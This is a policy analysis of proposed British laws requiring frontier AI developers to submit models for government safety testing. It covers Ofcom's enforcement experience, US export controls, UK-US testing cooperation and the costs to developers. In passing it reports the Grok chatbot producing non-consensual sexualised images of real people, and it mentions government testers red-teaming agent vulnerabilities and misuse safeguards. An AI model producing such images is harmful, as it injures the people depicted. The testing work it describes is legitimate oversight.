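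In August 2025 the site and another forum, Kiwi Farms, also sued in federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom from applying the Act to them. They argued among other things that Ofcom's notices had no legal effect in the United States, because Ofcom had sent them by email instead of using the treaty for such requests (Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void*). A testing Act could avoid that argument by making each listed developer appoint a British representative to receive notices. The EU's AI Act already requires something similar of most developers outside Europe.

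Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because foreign states and their agencies are generally immune from such suits. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (quoted in Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The ruling did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States, but it was discouraging for Ofcom. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by 4chan's lawyer Preston Byrne (2026), quotes the judge's observation that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all.

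For AI, the rule on penalties matters more than the Constitution. A developer might struggle to show that giving a model to government testers violates its freedom of speech, but a fine for refusing is a penalty whether or not speech is involved. Britain should therefore assume that it can collect a fine only from assets outside the United States.

On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, there would come a point when "we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political site Guido Fawkes's report of the hearing. Companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors, and three were running unchanged.

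The blocked sites are a partial success for Ofcom. The Act protects people in Britain and does not control what people elsewhere can see, as the law firm RPC explains in *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026). AISI would gain much less if a developer withheld a model from Britain. AISI would still not have the model, and a dangerous model hosted abroad could still harm British hospitals.

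Unpaid fines also understate compliance, because Ofcom mostly fines companies that have already resisted. Preston Byrne, who campaigns against the Act, writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused. Some of the others may have done very little, but most evidently preferred not to fight. A fine can also push a company that would rather stay in Britain to comply. In September a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000, including £30,000 for ignoring a request for information (Ofcom (2026)).

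### X negotiated

X, Elon Musk's social network, had much more to lose than 4chan. In January 2026 people were using its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept its investigation open.

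X kept making concessions. In May it promised to deal faster with reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, and by October it had met the agreed targets. It also blocked pornography for users who had not proved their age, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom began deciding on 14 October whether X had broken the law, and nine months into the investigation it had not fined the company.

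Ofcom had less success with xAI, which makes Grok. In February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The obstacle was the kind of service the Act covers, not where xAI is based. The Act covers AI images that people share on a social network but leaves out some chatbots that people use on their own (Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*). A testing Act would need to put the duty on whoever develops the model, even if another company offers it to the public.

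When big technology companies sue over regulation, they often do so in Britain. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data on content moderation, and the court found they had not shown that the work was disproportionately burdensome (Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). Meta has also challenged the penalties that Ofcom can impose (Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*). Bringing these cases shows that the companies expect British rulings to affect them. A testing Act should itself define which revenue counts towards a fine, or a developer could spend years contesting it.

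OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much more like X than like 4chan. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the other two have offices there, and all three want British customers. X's case suggests that they would comply with most of a testing duty, bargain over the rest and go to court about the details. It also suggests that a regulator without firm deadlines could still be investigating a model long after its developer had replaced it.

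Britain has more leverage over some Chinese developers than others. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, runs data centres in London and so has British business to lose. A laboratory that has no British business and posts its models online is in the same position as 4chan. It may also need Beijing's permission to share data with AISI, because Chinese law restricts what companies can give foreign law-enforcement bodies from data stored in China. AISI would probably have to test such a laboratory's models after release, and ministers would have to rely on orders to the companies that host the models for British customers.

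### The American system

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tests models under voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added another route. According to the newsletter The Default State, it directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to create a classified test of what models can do in cyber attacks. A model that crosses the test's threshold can become a "covered frontier model", which its developer may share with the government up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only the participating companies would see it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open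 Questions*, in the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unclear in October whether the framework stops these companies from sharing models with other governments.

The US government has also used much stronger powers. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The directive applied even to foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic withdrew both models. According to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Fable 5 returned on 1 July with checks on users' nationality, and Mythos 5 returned only for approved organisations. Legion, a legal start-up, went to court because its developers in Canada had lost access.

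On 26 June OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider release on 8 July. OpenAI complied but opposed making such government access the norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, Conner argues that all this means companies need permission in practice, though no law requires it. No single step amounts to licensing, but after what happened to Anthropic, other companies could hardly treat a request as optional. An analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, had reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

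The executive order rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully impose it without a statute, and that courts would stop any attempt. Conner's claim is compatible with these legal limits because it describes how companies behave. The GPT-5.6 launch supports him, since OpenAI waited for approval that it had no clear legal duty to seek.

A formal licence would at least come with published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the American process "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. A British Act with a 30-day limit would require more paperwork than an informal request from the White House, but companies would know when the process would end.

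### What each government knows

The December 2024 joint report on OpenAI's o1 shows that two governments can test the same model and get different results. The American testers used 40 public hacking challenges, of which o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. AISI used 47 challenges, some of them private, and o1 solved 36% of those at apprentice level, compared with 46% for the best other model. Both results could be right, because the challenges differed, but a government with only one of them would have had a misleading idea of how o1 compared with its rivals.

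The testers have also looked for different things. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, while AISI was attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI used both sets of findings, neither of which would have replaced the other.

| | American government | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Known areas of testing | Cyber attack, biology, software, security of agents, Chinese models | Cyber attack, biology and chemistry, safeguards, loss of control |
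| What it probably knows that the other does not | Results of the classified cyber test; the terms of the secret framework | Full records of the July 2026 incident; results from its private tests |
| Useful secret knowledge | American intelligence and weapons research | British intelligence and weaknesses in British networks |
| What it has shared publicly | Joint reports with AISI in 2024; some results on Chinese models | Joint reports in 2024; trends and some results for named models |
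| Influence over release | Requests backed by export controls | Advice |

The two governments may share much more in private, as close intelligence allies. But private sharing can stop without warning, and nothing public obliges CAISI to give AISI its results. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends secure channels through which governments could tell close allies about models' abilities and risks. With an agreement of that kind, ministers would know how much British testing they could safely drop.

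### Sharing the work

The strongest argument against Britain repeating American tests is the delay it could cause. If a model is ready for outside testing on 1 September, and the American government and then AISI each take 30 days, the developer can release it on 31 October. If both test at once, the developer can release it on 1 October. Developers would also save staff time if they had to explain each model only once. OpenAI has proposed making CAISI the US government's main institution for testing frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and OpenAI would have little reason to want the same tests run again in Britain.

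The objection is much weaker on substance. The executive order concentrates on cyber attack, so Britain may learn little about biological misuse or loss of control from American testing under it. Even on cyber attack, the US government is deciding what is safe enough for the United States. A weakness in software that only British hospitals use might reasonably be a low priority.

Joint tests would remove the most repetition. CAISI could run the standard hacking challenges while AISI tested safeguards and loss of control, and each could check a sample of the other's results. They ran joint tests in 2024, but joint testing requires both to have the model at the same time, and in September the White House asked for the Americans to go first.

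AISI could also accept American test results. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has been able to rely on drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration and a few other trusted regulators. It receives the other regulator's assessment and makes the final decision itself. AISI would likewise need the full results, not just notice of a pass, and they would have to cover the version that the developer plans to release in Britain.

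Aviation shows the danger of relying too much on another country's safety checks. European regulators largely accepted the American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, they did their own review before letting the plane fly again.

With a **single submission**, the developer would send one package of documents and test results to both governments, and each would decide what else to test. Project Orbis already does this for cancer medicines by letting companies apply to the American regulator and its partners, including Britain's, at about the same time. For AI, this would save engineers from answering the same questions in two formats. It is the easiest option to start with because it would work even if the governments disagreed about the results.

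The lightest option is a **fallback duty**, which would apply only if no trusted partner had tested the model. AISI could then concentrate on Chinese developers and on American ones outside their own government's scheme. But if American officials tested a model like Mythos 5.1, the British duty would not apply and AISI might learn nothing. A developer should therefore be exempt only once AISI has received the partner's results and agreed that they cover the dangers that matter to Britain. AISI could then run only the tests it still needed.

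### What if Washington forbids what London requires?

The June directive also applied to AISI's British testers, because the US government counts them as foreigners. If a British Act had required Anthropic to give them Mythos 5 that week, the company would have had to break either British or US law.

A complete ban on foreign access would not conflict with a duty that applied only to British releases, because the ban would also stop the developer from selling the model in Britain. A partial ban would be harder to deal with. The Brennan Center (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The US government let Fable 5 return to general use while keeping Mythos 5 restricted. It could likewise let a company sell a model with safeguards in Britain but forbid it to give AISI the version without them, which is the one AISI most needs.

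British courts would not automatically excuse the company. In a 2019 case involving an Iranian bank, the Court of Appeal confirmed that a court can order someone to disclose documents even if this breaks a foreign criminal law, after weighing how likely a prosecution is. Settling the matter in the Act in advance would be fairer and quicker. A developer could escape a fine if it showed AISI a binding foreign order and had applied for permission to share the model. An informal request, such as the one in September, would not count. The model would still stay off the British market until AISI had tested it or a minister had explained to Parliament why it should be released in Britain untested.

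This rule might encourage Washington to issue orders where it now makes requests. But an order needs a legal basis, and the people it affects can challenge it in court, as Legion did. Ministers would also know exactly what they had to negotiate.

Congress could make the conflict worse. Two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue foreign agencies that try to censor them. A company's lawyers might try to describe a ban on releasing a model as censorship, although AISI does not censor anyone. Britain could not easily object to such laws in principle, because its own Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament passed largely to resist American competition law, lets ministers forbid British businesses to obey certain foreign demands.

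The two governments have solved a similar problem before. American law used to stop technology companies from giving the contents of customers' messages directly to British police. An agreement signed in 2019, which took effect in October 2022, removed that obstacle for serious crimes. A testing agreement could give AISI standing permission to receive restricted models, and let American officials start a few days earlier if they wanted to. Washington may be open to this, since AISI was able to test Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards in late July, weeks after the export ban. Without an agreement, AISI would have to hope for the same access to each new model.

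## Would binding duties cost Britain access to models and investment?

A testing duty might delay some British releases by a few weeks, but the large American developers would probably stay, because their British sales are worth far more than one more test would cost them. Reynolds's warning about losing access could mean that developers would release models later in Britain, withhold them altogether, or move staff and investment elsewhere. Europe's experience supports the fear of delay much more than the other two. AISI is more likely to lose access than the public is, because a company can stop cooperating with it without losing customers.

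### Would models arrive later?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has measured how often models already arrive late. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared the American, European and British releases, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

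The companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States. The British figure is about 26 releases in eight years. It combines short delays with permanent absences, so it doesn't measure how long a typical British user waited.

Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest at the time by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European software developers could build products on the model as soon as Americans could. Delays became rarer, perhaps because the companies grew more commercial or because regulators explained the rules better.

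GovAI tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in its data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. The main legal obstacle was data protection, especially the rules on training with personal data. Data protection affected images, audio and live video more than text. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI thinks European regulators enforced them more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. A clear and predictable regulator can therefore prevent some delays without any change in the law.

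GovAI does not name safety testing as a cause of any delay and found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused one. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to Britain or the EU. Testing before release was common by then, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that CAISI alone had completed more than 40 assessments.

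But these tests were voluntary, and none of the three markets made companies wait for an official test, so GovAI's data cannot show that a compulsory wait would be harmless. A 30-day window would delay some launches by design. In the timetable set out earlier, the delay was six days for a company that involved AISI early and 23 days for one that did not.

John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). Delays could do serious harm in cyber security. Smith gives the example of a flaw that somebody discovered in October, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that experts think about 70% of websites use. If British defenders get a model a month after everyone else, attackers abroad have a month's head start.

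The effects would also spread beyond the AI companies' direct customers. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes that British organisations increasingly get AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so a delay to one model could hold back many products. An Act could reduce the harm by letting a few named defenders, such as the National Cyber Security Centre and the largest hospitals and banks, use a model during the 30 days. Developers know how to do this because they have already released several cyber models only to selected organisations.

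### Would developers withhold models altogether?

Companies have held products back from Europe for years. OpenAI's video tool Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It arrived at the end of February, less than three months after its American launch. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* adds that Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and that its AI assistant reached the EU 18 months after the United States.

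According to CEPA, the companies said they were being careful about privacy, competition and AI law, while many European policymakers suspected them of trying to make a political point. Both could be true, since a company with real doubts about a law also has no reason to hurry if its absence might persuade politicians to change the law.

The table lists these decisions alongside each company's position on binding rules. It uses the European Commission's list of signatories to the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act.

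| Company | EU code of practice | Examples of products delayed or withheld | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Sora, in the EU and UK | Called for licensing of powerful models in 2023; opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Signed | Claude's web app, in the EU | Supported California's SB 53 in 2025 |
| Google | Signed | Bard, Gemini and AI Overviews, in the EU | Warned in 2025 that the AI Act could slow Europe's use of AI |
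| Meta | Refused | Llama 4 and its AI assistant, in the EU | Said the code restricted innovation |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | None publicly known | Objected to the chapters on copyright and transparency |

None of these companies appears to have said publicly that it would leave Britain over a testing duty. The closest precedent is from May 2023, when Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and two years later it signed the code. The final Act differed from the draft he had criticised, so his threat may have influenced the changes.

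OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU five days after the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 there in November, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). Both companies published only very brief descriptions of their training data, although the Act requires a meaningful summary. By August 2026, when the Commission could start enforcing the rules, AI Accountability Lab had found summaries for 39 models and thought another 20 should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

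Some developers evidently preferred to stay and comply badly rather than comply fully or leave. Complying badly would be harder under a testing duty, because AISI would know at once if it had not received a model.

Most of the leading companies have also accepted a form of outside testing in Europe. Under the EU code of practice, they must have independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, unless they have shown that a model is as safe as an earlier one or cannot find a qualified evaluator (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025)). Companies had reasons to sign other than support for the code. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing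 American companies to sign.

Meta is the most likely of the large developers to withhold models from Britain. It had the highest rate of delays and non-releases in GovAI's data, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. But refusing to sign the code did not exempt it from the AI Act, as Kroet (2025) explained, and Meta continued to do business in Europe.

California's experience is less useful. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to eTrade for all. No developer is known to have withheld a model from Californians because of it, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco. But few companies would abandon California's engineers and investors just to avoid publishing the documents that SB 53 requires. In 2024 OpenAI warned that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed that bill, so the prediction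 can't be checked.

The American government cut off British users' access in 2026 even though Britain had no testing duty, so avoiding one does not guarantee access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the June export directive denied access even to people defending allied countries against cyber attacks. GovAI concluded that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

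### Would staff and investment go elsewhere?

The three developers that work most closely with AISI each have a substantial reason to be in London. Google DeepMind began there. OpenAI chose London in 2023 for its first office outside the United States, and in February 2026 it announced plans to make London its largest research centre abroad. Anthropic has had a London office since 2023. British universities and DeepMind have trained many of the researchers these companies want to hire.

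Moving those researchers to Zurich or Paris would not free a company from a testing duty that covered every listed developer doing business in Britain. A company might still move people in protest, or to keep its executives and property out of reach of British courts. This risk is another reason to limit managers' criminal liability to lying to AISI, because honest executives would then have little reason to leave.

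Data centres are a better example of the risk to investment. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a plan to install thousands of advanced chips in Britain with chipmaker Nvidia and the British company Nscale. It put the project on hold in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. Britain had no testing law, so OpenAI must have meant other rules, but the decision shows that a developer will delay British investment when it dislikes the conditions.

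A testing duty would add little to the cost of a data centre. It would not make electricity more expensive or a grid connection slower, and the developer would have to give AISI the same models to test even if it built the data centre in Norway. The investment most at risk is probably the kind companies offer as a political favour, which they can withdraw over any disagreement, including one about copyright or tax.

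Google pledged in September 2025 to invest £5 billion in Britain over two years, when Labour had not abandoned its manifesto promise to regulate the most powerful models. The pledge is only weak evidence that companies would accept such a law, because they may have guessed correctly that ministers would not introduce a bill soon.

Regulation could also bring in some business. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. A testing duty would help this industry if AISI hired outside firms to do some of the testing, but it would be rash to count on the resulting jobs to make up for a cancelled data centre.

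### What would a developer gain by leaving?

A threat to leave is credible if the company would be better off leaving than complying. The developer in the earlier discussion of fines has revenue of $50 billion a year, including an assumed 4%, or $2 billion, from Britain. If half of that is left after the cost of running the models, the developer makes $1 billion a year in profit from Britain.

Suppose the company releases six new models a year. For each test it assigns 20 people for a month, at $100,000 each, and spends another $3 million on computing, lawyers and secure facilities. That comes to $5 million a model, or $30 million a year.

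The company also loses money while British customers wait. If each new model would raise its revenue by 10%, the profit it loses from a month's delay in Britain is:

$2 billion ÷ 12 × 10% × ½ ≈ $8.3 million

Six such delays cost $50 million a year, so the duty costs $80 million in all. The table compares this with three other cases. The small developer has worldwide revenue of $500 million, earns the same share of it in Britain and releases two models a year.

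| Case | Yearly profit from Britain | Yearly cost of the duty | Would leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, six-day delay in Britain | $1 billion | $40 million | No |
| Large developer, 30-day delay in Britain | $1 billion | $80 million | No |
| Large developer, 30-day delay worldwide | $1 billion | $1.28 billion | Yes |
| Small developer, 30-day delay in Britain | $10 million | $10.2 million | Only just |

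The costs are guesses, but the large developer would be better off leaving Britain only if its true costs were more than 12 times the estimate. In the third case, where the law made the company postpone its launch everywhere or the company insisted on a single launch date, complying would mean giving up more than the British market is worth. That is another reason to delay release only in Britain.

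The fixed cost of a test matters more to a small developer than the delay. AISI could lower that cost by testing fewer of the developer's models or paying for the computing.

A month-long wait before release in Britain would be more difficult to apply to open-weight models, because a developer cannot easily publish the weights elsewhere and keep them from Britain. The wait would therefore delay release worldwide unless the company ignored it. Many of these models are free to download, so the company may earn almost nothing from British users and could lose little by writing a licence that excludes Britain. British companies would then be unable to use the model lawfully, but criminals would still download it.

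A company might also leave Britain at a loss to discourage other governments from copying the law. At $80 million per country, identical duties in Britain and 12 similar countries would cost the large developer $1.04 billion a year, slightly more than its British profit. If leaving persuaded the other 12 not to follow Britain, the developer would save money overall. This is a good reason for Britain to accept other countries' test results and encourage them to accept AISI's, so that a developer expects one shared test instead of 13.

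Ritchie and colleagues warned in 2025 that companies might leave if Britain imposed requirements they did not already meet. They thought the EU was more likely than Britain to set standards that companies follow worldwide, because its market is larger. They therefore advised Britain to align its rules with the EU's and with the Seoul commitments. Alignment would reduce the $5 million cost per test in the calculation above, since a developer could reuse much of the work it had done for the EU.

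If the duty applied to the company instead of to each British release, the developer could no longer avoid a test by keeping one specialised model out of the country, and would have to give up the whole $1 billion to do so. A threat to leave would therefore be less believable, but Britain would lose much more if it wrongly assumed the company would stay.

The calculation also assumes that the developer is free to choose. A company that depends on the US government for contracts and export permission could put even an informal request from it ahead of $1 billion of British profit.

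### Would AISI lose its early access?

A company would lose customers if it stopped selling in Britain, but only free advice and some goodwill if it stopped showing AISI its unreleased models. The loss of access that some officials fear is therefore much more believable than the threat Reynolds described. Legal powers might also make engineers less forthcoming, even if their company obeyed the law.

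The riskiest time would be between the announcement of a bill and the day its powers took effect. Companies would have a reason to be annoyed, and ministers could not yet compel them to provide access. If this period lasted ten months, as it did for the Office for Budget Responsibility, AISI could miss several generations of models. Ministers could reduce the risk by agreeing temporary terms with the main developers before publishing the bill, and bringing the duty to provide access into force as soon as the bill became law.

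In the EU, two companies responded differently when the Commission was about to gain powers over them. IAPP reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model, while the Commission's talks with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. Both companies faced the same law, so the prospect of binding powers neither guaranteed cooperation nor prevented it.

Britain has had a milder version of the same experience since October 2026, when the government proposed its AI clause and a Commons committee then called for statutory access. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Two OpenAI tools completed AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin. Talk of legislation did not end OpenAI's cooperation, although neither proposal was law, so the company had little to resent yet.

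AISI also has more to lose with some companies than with others. OpenAI and Anthropic now give it more help than any Act would probably require, and either could cut back to the legal minimum if it resented the new duties. Meta and xAI might otherwise not show AISI a model until launch, so even grudging compliance would give it 30 days with the model beforehand.
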